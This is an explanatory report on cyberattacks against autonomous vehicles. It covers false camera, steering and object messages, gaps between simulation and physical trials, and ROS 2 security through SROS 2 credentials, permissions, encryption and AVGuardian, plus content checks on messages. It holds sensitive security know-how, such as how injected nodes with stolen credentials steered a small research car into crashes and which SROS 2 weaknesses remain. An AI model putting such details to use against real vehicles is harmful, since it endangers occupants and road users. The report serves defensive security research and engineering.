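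In the example that Berdich and Groza describe, the collision came 1.5 seconds in, before an average driver could have reacted. In a trial on a physical car in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, false camera images made the car drive into a dummy vehicle 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the emergency system's warning. An automatic system can respond sooner than a person, provided its own data is correct.

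### Unintended acceleration

In the OpenPilot tests, the driver had the most time to respond to false acceleration commands, an average of 5.0 seconds before the hazard. The hazard is an unsafe distance from the vehicle ahead, so the collision comes a little later. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react has about 2.5 seconds to brake before the hazard.

This extra time helps only if the driver notices the problem or an automatic system steps in. The outcome also depends on how much false data reaches the vehicle. In the cruise-control model that Berdich and Groza tested, random acceleration values caused no collision when few got through. At the two highest levels of false data tested, the car crashed at about 65 and 88 km/h.

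### Leaving the lane

False steering commands leave the driver the least time to react. When Zhou and colleagues falsified only the steering, the car reached a hazard in 1.3 to 1.4 seconds, before an average driver would have reacted. OpenPilot's designers aim to leave at least one second before a wrong steering command takes the car significantly off its path, which is enough time only for a very quick driver.

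Chen and colleagues found that a driver who reacted to false turns in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40.0% at 3.5 seconds. On a road with a quarter of the normal grip, similar to ice, the safeguards prevented 18.3% of these accidents, compared with 47.3% on a dry road. In that test the emergency braking used false data, so a system with its own sensor might have done better.

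The steering test in *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* showed that a defence against the steering bias was only partly effective, but it adds little else to these figures.

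## Checking whether a simulated result carries over to a physical vehicle

Most of the crashes described so far happened in simulators. The same false message might do more or less harm to a physical car, because every simulator leaves something out. Driving software has crashed in simulation and then driven safely on a physical car, and the reverse has happened too. A few researchers have sent false messages to physical vehicles, but only in small trials.

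### False messages on a small research car

Sakib and colleagues tested a QCar2, a small research car, on a route with four stop signs. One node published camera images, and a second checked them for stop signs. A third turned the sign reports into driving commands, and a fourth passed the commands to the motors. The researchers had enabled SROS 2, which admits only nodes with valid credentials. An intruder on the same network could not see any protected topics without credentials, but with stolen ones, its node joined the system and the other nodes accepted its messages.

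| False message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Command to stop | Braked and stayed still on a clear path |
| Command to accelerate | Sped up suddenly and crashed |
| Command to steer | Turned abruptly and left its route |
| Stop sign reported closer than it was | Stopped too early |
| Stop sign reported further away than it was | Failed to stop at the sign |

These trials resolve a question that *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* left open. On the QCar2, an injected node joined a secured network, and its messages overrode those from the genuine nodes and moved a physical car.

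These results are much weaker evidence of how often the spoofing would work. Sakib and colleagues describe one isolated trial for each row and give no success rates. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with any true success rate above about 5%. The real rate is probably much higher, because the control node seems to have acted on whatever distance it received, but only repeated trials could confirm that.

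The published account also gives no speed for the crash, and it records the missed stop sign as a "collision risk", not a collision. Its table lists the steering trial under the stop-sign topic, probably by mistake. The text lists lidar data among the targets, but none of the five trials falsified it.

The car was also easy to mislead. It relied on a single sign detector, and its controller braked when the reported distance fell below a threshold. The researchers describe no tracking program, second sensor or command gate that might have caught the false values. A car with these safeguards might well have stopped at the sign.

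It is also uncertain whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size one. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, and only one of those studies examined this question.

### One small car, errors in both directions

Engineers call the differences between a simulation and the physical vehicle the reality gap. A simulator gives false confidence if it misses failures that happen on the vehicle, and a false alarm if it shows failures that don't.

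Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors with one small car and its simulated copy. They sent no malicious messages. The car had to stay on an indoor track and avoid two obstacles, using either of two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other was modular, with separate programs to detect obstacles with a depth sensor, plan a path and control the car.

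The researchers also tested the car in mixed reality, in which the physical car drives on the physical track while software adds simulated obstacles to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| Course | Driving system | Physical car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Neural network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
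| Hard | Neural network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Neural network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation agreed with the physical car only where neither ever failed. Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. If the modular system were equally reliable in both settings, a split as uneven as 4 failures to 0 would occur about 8% of the time. Under the same assumption, the neural network's split of 5 to 0 would occur less than 1% of the time.

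Perception explains most of the disagreement. The network was trained on real camera images, and the simulated ones looked quite different, which probably caused its false alarms on the hard course. In the unfamiliar room, the real background caused the network to make errors that the plainer simulated one did not. The modular system's failures also came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, both the physical and the simulated car completed all eight runs.

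A simulation may be more reliable for false object reports than for false camera images, because object reports bypass perception. But on a physical car, a false report arrives among genuine reports that contain errors, and a simulator that supplies perfect reports leaves those errors out.

The mixed-reality runs also work as a test of false sensor data, although the researchers ran them for a different purpose. The physical car reacted to obstacles that existed only in its messages, and it failed as often with these as with real ones. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) similarly describes a modular agent on a physical vehicle that stopped for both a real obstacle and its simulated copy, with only a small difference in path.

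Whether a simulated result for false control commands carries over to a physical car depends less on perception than on how accurately the simulator reproduces the car's motion. In their 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical steering commands to a simulated car and a physical one. The simulated car turned with an average radius of about 0.98 metres in either direction, while the physical car's radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The simulation matched right turns more closely, perhaps because the researchers had calibrated it on them.

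This difference would affect the time a car takes to leave its lane. On a curve of radius *R*, a car drifts sideways by a small distance *y* after travelling roughly

*s* = √(2*Ry*)

For a left turn, the simulated car would therefore reach the lane line in about 74% of the distance the physical car needs (√(0.98 / 1.79)). At the same speed, the time available to correct a false steering command would be about a quarter shorter in the simulation than in the physical car.

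The speed results are harder to use because they contradict each other. With identical throttle commands for three seconds, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% further than the physical one but at a much lower average speed.

### Why a simulation may overstate the harm

Many simulations leave out safeguards that a physical car would have. In the 2023 OpenPilot tests, switching off emergency braking raised the share of hazards that remained from 20.3% to 81.9%. A simulation without this one system would therefore make false acceleration commands look about four times as dangerous.

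Leaving out part of the driving agent can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. For example, the false steering that Wong and colleagues induced in TCP would have looked dangerous if TCP had been tested without its route rules. Leaving out redundant sensors can have the same effect, as in the traffic simulation whose cars had no camera or radar.

A remote operator usually takes over once a driverless car has reached a safe state, according to Shen and colleagues' 2022 survey *SoK* (not the 2026 survey with the same short title). A simulated car that stops for a phantom obstacle may stay there until its time runs out, and the researchers then record a failed trip. With an operator's help, the same mistake might delay a physical car by a few minutes. But the operator would come too late to prevent a rear-end collision, and the survey warns that attackers could target the remote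 connection.

Simulators can also make an attack easier to carry out. Wong and colleagues found that simulated daylight bleached the colours of their road patterns, so they switched off lighting effects on the patterns. A pattern on a real road would have to work in changing light.

Access is a separate problem. A researcher can usually change any value in a simulator, whereas the intruder on the QCar2's network could do nothing without credentials. The overall risk is

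P(harm) = P(access) × P(harm | access)

where the last term is the probability of harm once the attacker has access. Most simulations estimate only that term.

### Why a simulation may understate the harm

A simulation with simplified traffic can miss the consequences of a mistake, such as rear-end collisions after needless braking or knock-on effects like the one in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*.

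A simulator that waits for the driving software can also make a simulated car react faster than a real one would. At 50 km/h, an extra delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, which could turn a near miss into a collision. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only two modelled computing delays and three examined whether simulated communication matched real communication. Curran and colleagues criticise research on autonomous vehicles for focusing on accuracy and neglecting timing.

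The 2025 experiments with the small car don't settle whether a simulated result carries over to a physical vehicle. The researchers checked that the whole system ran in real time, but the driving software ran on the same workstation in both settings. This made the comparison fair, but it could not show what would happen if the software ran on a slower computer inside the car.

A simulation could overstate or understate the danger if real people react differently from the simulated ones. An attentive person might do better than the simulated driver in the OpenPilot tests, and someone looking at a phone might do much worse. Curran and colleagues point out that cyclists and pedestrians are also hard to predict. Only one of the 235 studies compared human driving in a real vehicle with driving in a virtual one.

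Perfect simulated sensors can also hide weaknesses. On the hard course, the modular system failed in half of its physical runs without any interference. A system that close to failure probably has little margin for a false message, but its flawless simulated runs would not show this.

### The same falsification in both settings

The most direct check is to feed the same false data to a simulated vehicle and a physical one, then measure how differently they drive. Such published comparisons seem rare, and the closest ones compare only what the detector recognised.

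In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues tested a stop sign altered to escape detection in a simulator and on a real road. Over 20 physical drives, the average correlation between the simulated and physical detection results was 0.75 (range 0.62 to 0.80). They consider this accurate enough for their purpose.

A correlation of 0.75 means that the simulated results account for about 56% of the variation in the physical ones (0.75² ≈ 0.56). The detection rates could still differ, because the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if the simulator always gave exactly half the true rate. The researchers also didn't compare whether the car stopped, which matters most for safety.

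*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) compares real and simulated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across a camera image. The researchers applied both to the same 100 images at three levels of severity, and the accuracy of several detectors fell by similar amounts. This is good evidence that the simulated strips are realistic. But the researchers didn't use the images to drive a car. They also copied the number and position of the strips from the real interference, so the test doesn't show whether a simulator could predict them for a moving car.

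In the 2023 OpenPilot study's physical trial, a car hit a dummy vehicle. This gives general support to the simulated crash results, but one demonstration cannot show whether the simulated crash rate was accurate.

Cost and danger help explain the shortage. Shen and colleagues estimate that a suitable vehicle costs about $250,000, not including a test site, and many trials are meant to make the vehicle crash. Only 16 of the 63 studies and defences they surveyed measured any effect on driving, whether simulated or physical.

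### A checklist for carry-over

These six questions help a reader judge whether a result is likely to hold for a particular vehicle:

- **Same software:** Did the researchers test the complete driving software that the vehicle uses, in the same version?
- **Same message path:** Did the false message travel through the vehicle's middleware, with its security settings on and the genuine sender still publishing?
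- **Realistic timing:** Did the software have to keep up with a moving car on the vehicle's own computer and network?
- **Vehicle limits present:** Did the test include the command limits, emergency braking, fallback systems and, where the vehicle requires one, a driver?
- **Several scenarios:** Did the researchers vary the speed, road and traffic, and put vehicles behind the car?
- **Repeated runs:** Did they repeat each test often enough to measure a rate, both with and without the false message?

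In the simulated tests in Shen and colleagues' survey, one altered stop sign made the car cross the stop line at 10 miles per hour, but not at any speed tested from 15 to 30. The range of scenarios matters because testing only the lowest speed would have made the sign seem far more dangerous than it was.

Repeating simulated runs cannot correct for a fault in the simulator. The neural network failed all five simulated runs on the hard course, yet the physical car completed all five of its runs.

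The table applies the checklist to the QCar2 trials and to Wong and colleagues' study in CARLA.

| Check | QCar2 trials | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same software | Yes for the QCar2, but its controller was very simple | Complete, unmodified agents, but none known to drive a deployed vehicle |
| Same message path | Yes, with SROS 2 on and genuine nodes running | No; the simulated camera saw a pattern on the road |
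| Realistic timing | Yes for this car and network | Not shown, because the agents drove only in the simulator |
| Vehicle limits present | None described | The agents' own rules and controllers, but no separate emergency braking described |
| Several scenarios | One route, with five kinds of false message | Three agents and two places in one simulated town |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Three for the stopping test on TCP, all with the same result |

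The QCar2 trials are convincing about the message path, so an engineer whose vehicle uses ROS 2 should take seriously the possibility that a node with stolen credentials could control it. They are weak evidence of whether that vehicle would crash, because its safeguards may be much better than the QCar2's. Wong and colleagues' study is stronger on how a vehicle would respond, because it tests complete driving agents, but it does not test whether an intruder could deliver a false message.

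A useful next step would be to build a simulated copy of the QCar2 and send the five false messages to both cars many times. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that such comparisons report separately how often the simulator does not reproduce a physical failure and how often it produces one that does not occur on the physical car. An overall agreement rate could be high only because most runs were easy.

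## Protecting the message layer: identity, permissions and encryption

In the QCar2 trials, an intruder without credentials could not reach the car's protected topics, but one with stolen credentials made the car crash. Both happened because ROS 2's security functions check which programs may use a topic and whether anyone has changed a message on the way, but not whether the message is true.

### From certificate to protected message

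SROS 2 assigns nodes to security enclaves. An enclave holds one or more nodes, which share an identity and a set of permissions. ROS 2's security overview lists six files for each enclave, three for identity and three for permissions.

A certificate authority, usually run by whoever builds the system, gives each enclave an identity by signing a certificate that links the enclave's name to a public key. The enclave keeps the matching private key. When a perception node and a planning node first make contact, they exchange certificates, and each checks the authority's signature on the other's. Each must also prove that it holds the right private key, so a copied certificate is not enough. These checks stop an injected node without credentials, such as a program on a laptop plugged into the car's network.

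A node that passes this check still needs permission for each topic. According to ROS 2 Design's *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, a node has access only where a rule allows it. Each enclave's permission file contains its rules, and a separate governance file sets network-wide rules, such as whether outsiders may join. The authority signs both files, so a node can't gain access by editing them. These permissions stop a known sender from publishing where it shouldn't. If the entertainment system's permission file lists only a topic for the car's screens, other nodes will accept the system's messages there but reject a trajectory from it.

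The last step protects messages in transit. As Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), explain, DDS normally uses a method called AES-GCM. It encrypts the message and also adds an authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key:

code = *F*(key, message)

The receiver recalculates the code and discards the message if the result differs. Someone on the network who changes a gentle brake command into a hard one can't calculate the matching code without the key. If the code has 128 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts.

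Encryption does less to stop false messages, because an attacker can send one without reading any others. It may still reduce the harm, because DriveFI found that only a small fraction of moments in a drive were dangerous, and an attacker who can't read the car's speed or the distance to the vehicle ahead will find those moments harder to identify.

A setup mistake can leave a node unprotected without any obvious sign. *Setting up security*, in the ROS 2 documentation, demonstrates this with a subscriber that cannot find its keys. By default, the subscriber still starts in unprotected mode but receives nothing, because it can't decrypt the messages. A planning node in this state would get no object reports. The stricter Enforce setting prevents such a node from starting, so the mistake is noticed before the car moves. The default is riskier still if every node lacks its keys, because the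 nodes would probably exchange messages normally, without protection, and the car's driving would not reveal the problem.

### Least privilege and AVGuardian

Permission files help only if they are strict. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. Deng and colleagues found that most of the permission files in ROS 2's official example projects granted more than the nodes needed, and developers often copy such examples.

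Even a strict permission file may allow too much, because it grants access to whole topics. In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues (2020) found that nodes in Apollo and Autoware rarely had access to a topic they didn't need. But a single message can contain dozens of fields, and a node that needs one of them gets them all. Some nodes received fields they never used. Others only had to copy a field from one message to another but could also change it.

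In Apollo 5.0, the researchers found 520 unnecessary permissions to read a field and 61 to change one. These made up 69% of the fields that nodes received and 30% of those they published. The researchers did not make a full count for Autoware, but one of their examples is a node that passed on steering, acceleration and brake commands and could have rewritten any of them.

Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who had taken over part of Apollo's satellite-positioning software. A node in that software copies the car's position and orientation into a message that perception uses to place obstacles. When the node changed these values, the vehicle ahead seemed to be further away and in another lane, and the simulated car hit it. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and thought it probably came from the broad message formats they had chosen to encourage outside contributions.

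AVGuardian, the researchers' tool, derives narrower permissions from the source code. It follows each field of an incoming message along every path the code could take and records whether the node uses, changes or merely copies it. If the code might change a field, the node keeps its permission to change it.

This caution matters because withdrawing a permission that a node needs could break the driving software. The target or order of some calls and events in Apollo's code is settled only while the program runs. The tool has special handling for these cases, without which 30 of its 611 findings would have been wrong. The researchers checked the results against recorded drives, randomly varied messages and their own reading of the code, and found no wrongly withdrawn permissions.

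The middleware then enforces the narrower permissions. Before a message leaves the publisher, the middleware blanks any fields that the subscriber doesn't use. It prevents unauthorised changes with digital signatures. In the positioning example, this takes three steps:

1. One node decodes the satellite data and publishes the car's position. The middleware signs the position together with the time.
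2. A second node copies the position and its signature into a new message.
3. Before perception receives the new message, the middleware checks that the position still matches the signature.

If the second node has copied the position correctly, the check succeeds and perception receives the message. If the node has changed the position, the check fails, and the middleware reports a violation and fetches the latest position from the first node. An ordinary permission file would have allowed the altered message too, because the second node may publish on that topic.

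The signed time prevents the second node from reusing an old position that still carries a valid signature. In the recorded drive the researchers examined, only positions at least four seconds old would have moved the obstacle out of the car's lane, while genuine positions arrived in under 110 milliseconds.

Enforcement raised the average time between a position update and the resulting control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds, with a worst case of 138. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds, and about 39 centimetres in the 28 milliseconds between the original average and the worst case. Hong and colleagues measured these times on a server using recorded data, and expected a real car's computer to be faster.

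The overhead on a current vehicle could still be higher. The researchers signed messages with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are shorter than current standards recommend, and longer RSA keys take more time. They also built the enforcement into the first generation of ROS. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo switched to Cyber RT in version 3.5. Using the enforcement with Cyber RT or ROS 2 would require rebuilding it and measuring its overhead again.

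AVGuardian also can't protect fields that a node needs to change, which made up 142 of the 203 published fields in Apollo. A perception node must be able to write the positions of obstacles, so a compromised one can still report a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Weaknesses in SROS 2 and how far they have been repaired

Deng and colleagues built a formal model of ROS 2's communication and used software to search it for states that broke a security requirement, such as a node using a topic without permission. They found four weaknesses, each present in all three versions of ROS 2 they examined. Two let a robot keep using a topic after the system's owner had withdrawn its permission. The other two revealed information about how the system was arranged.

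The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled one robot in a fleet, with valid credentials. In trials with three small physical robots, false position messages made another robot crash into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot stopped working instead, because its commands conflicted with what its sensors detected.

These weaknesses probably matter less inside one car than in a fleet, where robots change tasks and permissions often. They would matter most after a theft, when an engineer needs to be sure the stolen credentials no longer work.

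The maintainers of ROS 2 responded but have only partly fixed the problem. The researchers' project page, *secure sros2*, records that the maintainers contacted them in December 2021 and had added certificate revocation to the development version by July 2022. A revocation list names unexpired certificates that nodes should no longer trust. According to Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*, developers can include such a list from the 2022 Humble release onwards. Deng and colleagues write in their paper's summary that the maintainers implemented the suggested remedy, but in the body they describe instructions for revoking certificates by hand and say that a complete, automatic solution was still missing.

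*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, a later study by Xia, Gao and Shi (presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025), found that the link between a node and its credentials is also weak. They examined systems that run software from several developers and report that SROS 2 ties credentials to a node's name, so if the credentials leak, another node with a suitable name can use them. They also found ways for a malicious node to escape its restrictions.

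Xia and colleagues point out that SROS 2 authenticates nodes but gives subscribers no way to filter messages by sender. When they published false positions in Autoware on a topic that several programs share, the car's estimated location moved well away from its true location. They warn that this could cause emergency braking or a collision, but they don't report either.

The researchers suggest tying each set of credentials to one specific node and letting subscribers verify the sender of every message. The maintainers acknowledged the findings and discussed them at a meeting, but the paper reports no fix. It also says that an administrator can cancel leaked credentials only by waiting for them to expire or by replacing the security files on every node and restarting. However, Humble, the version the researchers tested, supports revocation lists, which the paper seems to overlook. ROS Index's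 *sros2 repository* shows that SROS 2 was updated in December 2025, but this alone doesn't show that anyone has fixed the link between nodes and credentials.

The DDS products that ROS 2 runs on can have their own security flaws. Ubuntu's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* describes 13 that researchers reported across six products, seven of them rated highly severe. The US cybersecurity agency issued a warning, and several vendors quickly provided fixes. An engineer assessing a vehicle needs to know which DDS product and version it uses, and whether security is turned on.

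### Costs, adoption and newer middleware

Security adds delay because the sender and receiver must process every message. For a message of *n* bytes, the extra delay is roughly

extra delay = *a* + *bn*

where *a* is a fixed cost for each message and *b* is the cost for each byte. The fixed cost dominates for a small message such as a brake command, while the cost per byte matters more for a camera image.

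Recent measurements fit this pattern. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested DDS security on wired and wireless connections for medical equipment. Security increased the delay for small messages, most noticeably at 32 bytes, and reduced the rate at which the system could send them unless it sent them in batches. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured delays in ROS 2 with DDS security, with a VPN, and with both, and describes the delays they add as cumulative.

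Neither study tested a car. A few extra milliseconds would barely affect a car's stopping distance. Reduced throughput could be a bigger problem if the car's computer already has trouble processing its camera and lidar data. To find out, an engineer would have to measure delays and lost messages on that computer with every sensor running.

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, argue that DDS security slows control too much on small computers. They ran their robot without encryption and did not measure the slowdown. The QCar2, also a small vehicle, completed its trials with SROS 2 enabled, so the argument doesn't hold for every small robot.

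There is little evidence on how often developers switch the protections on. Gonzales and colleagues describe unencrypted communication as standard in field robots, but give no count. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, surveyed 130 publications relevant to remotely operated four-legged robots and rated defences on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. Protections for communication scored 7 to 9, while defences for perception mostly scored 3 to 5. These ratings suggest that message protection is ready, but not how many robots or cars use it. Because the protections are off by default, a buyer shouldn't assume that a vehicle built on ROS 2 has them on.

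Middleware choices have also widened. ROS 2 documentation's *Release Lyrical Luth*, which covers the May 2026 release, lists Fast DDS as the default and Zenoh at the same top level of support. Zenoh is newer and doesn't use DDS, so it can't rely on DDS's security functions. According to ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools*, a separate tool converts SROS 2 policies and keys into Zenoh settings for access control, authentication and encryption. Zenoh's router, a program that helps nodes connect, needs its own keys and certificate. A team that moves a protected car from DDS to Zenoh must therefore set up and test its security again.

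ROS 2 does not support secure communication between middleware from different vendors. If a supplier's lidar software uses a different DDS product from the carmaker's, the carmaker has to change one of the two or leave the connection between them unprotected.

Deng et al. and Xia et al. both tested Fast DDS, so their results don't show how well Zenoh would resist the same attacks. Zenoh might have the same weak link between nodes and credentials, because its settings come from the same SROS 2 files.

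### What valid credentials still allow

Someone who steals the perception node's credentials can publish a false object report that passes every check. The certificate is valid, the permission file allows the node to publish on that topic, and the authentication code matches because the sender calculated it from the false content.

The same happens if someone changes a message after a node creates it but before the security functions sign it. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed on a physical robot arm with SROS 2 enabled that the receiver accepts such a message as genuine. ROS 2's maintainers have acknowledged the finding.

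Permissions still limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. Credentials from the entertainment system won't let the thief brake the car if that system's permission file is strict, but credentials from the control node will. This is a good reason to give each safety-critical node its own enclave. If the control node shares an enclave with a logging program, a thief who steals the logging program's credentials can also publish brake commands.

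### Protecting keys, software and the flow of information

Researchers and developers have proposed several additions that make credentials harder to steal or misuse, such as keeping private keys in a security chip. SROS 2 normally stores keys as files in a directory described in the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore*, and an intruder who copies the files can use them elsewhere. A chip can sign data without releasing the key. Notes from the ROS 2 Security Working Group in 2020 include a proposal to let SROS 2 refer to keys through a standard interface for such hardware, but not all implementations supported this, and the notes contain no test results. A chip would offer less protection against an intruder who controls the car's computer, because that intruder could use the chip to sign false messages.

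The certificate authority's private key needs even more protection, since anyone who has it can create credentials for new nodes. The car doesn't need this key to drive, so the manufacturer can store it outside the car.

Verifying software packages guards against a different attack, in which malicious code enters the car inside a package. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers, some of them for important functions such as planning. Haque, Erfan and colleagues recommend signed builds and a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. A signature shows who released a package and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious update from a trusted developer would still pass. If a component is later found to be bad, the manufacturer can use the bill of materials to look up which vehicles contain it.

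Engineers can also inspect a package before installing it. Xia and colleagues built a tool that searches a package's code for the topics it uses. In a test on 123 packages, the tool found 92.6% of the 539 topics that the researchers had identified by hand, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. If a package for displaying maps used the topic for brake commands, an engineer would have reason to reject it. But the test covered ordinary packages, and malicious code might hide the topics it uses.

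Hardware attestation checks a computer's software when the computer starts. A security chip records and signs a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the software. Even a small change to the software produces a different fingerprint, and another computer admits the machine only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. Gonzales and colleagues fitted such a chip, a Trusted Platform Module, to a small ROS 2 robot, and the check added 314 milliseconds at start-up. This delay would hardly matter in a car, since it comes before the car moves.

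All four attack scenarios in that study targeted the network, and none involved altered software or an unauthorised robot, so they didn't test whether the check works. At 314 milliseconds, it is at least fast enough to be practical. A check at start-up also misses a program that an attacker takes over during the drive. The survey *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal, DDS Security+, to add attestation by such a chip to DDS itself.

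Information-flow control follows data from one program to the next. AVGuardian does this for individual fields when it checks that a position has reached perception unchanged. *Privadome* (Pillai, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to whole programs on delivery drones. Its system, PD-ROS, records which topics each program may use, and trusted hardware signs the record. A member of the public can then check that the drone's other programs receive video only after software has blurred people's faces. On a computer similar to those in drones, PD-ROS needed modestly more processing and power.

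A car could use the same method to show that only the perception node could send object reports to planning. After a crash, investigators could use the signed record to rule out other programs as the source of a false report. They would still have to find out whether the perception node was compromised or had made a mistake.

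## Checking what messages say before acting on them

A false object report sent with stolen credentials passes every check on its sender, so the receiving software has to check the report's content. It can test whether a value is in range, recent, physically possible, and consistent with other sensors and the car's own motion. Control commands can go through one more check just before they reach the vehicle. When a message fails any of these checks, the car needs a safe way to carry on or stop.

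### Format, range and freshness

ROS 2 already rejects messages of the wrong type. The simplest further test is a range check, which rejects a stop sign reported at minus five metres or at four kilometres. Range checks take little computation, but they miss any wrong distance that falls within the limits.

A range check can also let "not a number" through. In *LLMSec-AV*, Haque and colleagues give the example of a steering controller that limits its output by comparing it with a maximum and a minimum. Both comparisons are false when the output is "not a number", so neither limit takes effect and the invalid value reaches the steering. The controller needs a separate test that the value is a valid number.

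A freshness check compares a message's timestamp with the current time. At 50 km/h, a report one second old places a stop sign about 14 metres too far away. If a node stops publishing, there is no new timestamp to check, so the subscriber also needs a limit on how long it waits for a message. According to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* page, a monitor reports an error when no control command arrives for one second. Autoware's *mrm handler*, the program that manages fallbacks, has a default limit of 0.5 seconds for one of its status messages, after which the car makes an emergency stop. A shorter limit reduces the time the car can drive without guidance, but makes it more likely that a brief computer delay will stop the car.

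### What Autoware checks

In their August 2026 study, Haque and colleagues analysed 1,857 of Autoware's source files and found 2,274 validation checks.

| Type of check | What it tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or threshold | Whether a value is above or below a limit | 1,789 | 78.7% |
| Container | Whether a list has the expected contents | 391 | 17.2% |
| Null | Whether the data exists at all | 43 | 1.9% |
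| Timeout or staleness | Whether the data is recent enough | 22 | 1.0% |
| Numeric validity | Whether the value is a proper number | 6 | 0.3% |

These types add up to 2,251, which leaves 23 checks of other kinds.

The small numbers at the bottom of the table justify a closer look at Autoware, but they don't show that it lacks protection against stale data, because one check can cover many messages. The monitor for control commands, for example, comes from a general-purpose package, and engineers set its time limits in a configuration file. The same few lines of code could monitor dozens of topics, but a count of checks in the source code would include them only once.

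The large number of range checks is just as hard to interpret. Haque and colleagues classified the checks with heuristics, so some of the comparisons they counted may be ordinary driving logic, such as a test of whether the car has stopped. A limit that is far too generous counts the same as a strict one. The total also doesn't show whether the checks are in the right places or what the software does when one fails.

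*LLMSec-AV* examined later corrections to Autoware and found 17 places where developers had fixed a weakness by adding a missing check next to the affected line. Conventional code-analysis tools seem poor at finding weaknesses of this kind in advance. The study tested four of them on 46 places that developers later corrected, and the best tool found one. The best result from a language model was 35, but it flagged so much code that flagging the same amount at random would have found about 18.

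### The stop-sign calculation

A value can be in range and recent but still impossible, given the values before it. Suppose a car is moving at 1 metre per second towards a stop sign, and perception reports the distance ten times a second. The sign is fixed, so each report should place it about 0.1 metres nearer than the last. If *v* is the car's speed and Δ*t* is the time since the previous report,

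expected distance = previous distance − *v*Δ*t*

Now suppose the reports give 8.0, 7.9 and 7.8 metres, and then 3.0. The expected distance was 7.7 metres, so the last report is 4.7 metres too short. For it to be true, the car would have had to cover 4.8 metres in a tenth of a second, a speed of about 173 km/h.

The check needs some tolerance because real detectors are imprecise. If each reported distance can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the change between two honest reports can differ from the expected change by up to 0.6 metres. An engineer might reject a report only when the difference is larger than that. This tolerance is six times the distance the car moves between reports, but a false jump of several metres would still exceed it. The calculation should also use the actual time between reports. If three reports go missing, the next one should place the sign 0.4 metres nearer, and a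 check that assumed 0.1 metres would be wrong by 0.3 metres, which is half the tolerance.

A jump in the reported distance shows that two reports conflict, but not which one is wrong. If the next reports give 2.9 and 2.8 metres, the detector may have been measuring a sign further up the road before it found the right one. If an injected node and the real detector publish on the same topic, the distances may alternate between two series, each plausible on its own. The car then needs other evidence to choose between them.

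The check also misses an error that is present from the start. If a badly calibrated camera overestimated every distance by 30%, the sign would appear to come 0.13 metres nearer with each report, well within the tolerance, and the car would stop too late.

Moving objects are harder to check. Software can reject a report of a pedestrian who covers five metres in a tenth of a second, since nobody runs that fast. But a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can appear as suddenly as a fake one, with no earlier reports to compare, and rejecting that report could kill someone.

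### Agreement with other sensors and with the car's motion

A second sensor can help with both the miscalibrated camera and the sudden pedestrian. If the camera reports a pedestrian ten metres ahead in clear view, the lidar should usually detect something there too. A map can be the second source for fixed objects such as stop signs, although it won't include a temporary sign at roadworks.

It is less clear what the car should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera detects 95% of pedestrians, a lidar detects 90%, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, it responds to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of them and misses 14.5%, compared with 5% using the camera alone. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it misses only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, but a phantom in either sensor's data will stop the car. One compromise is to slow down for a single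 report and brake hard once the other sensor confirms it. Real sensors tend to fail together, for instance in heavy rain, so the 0.5% miss rate is too low.

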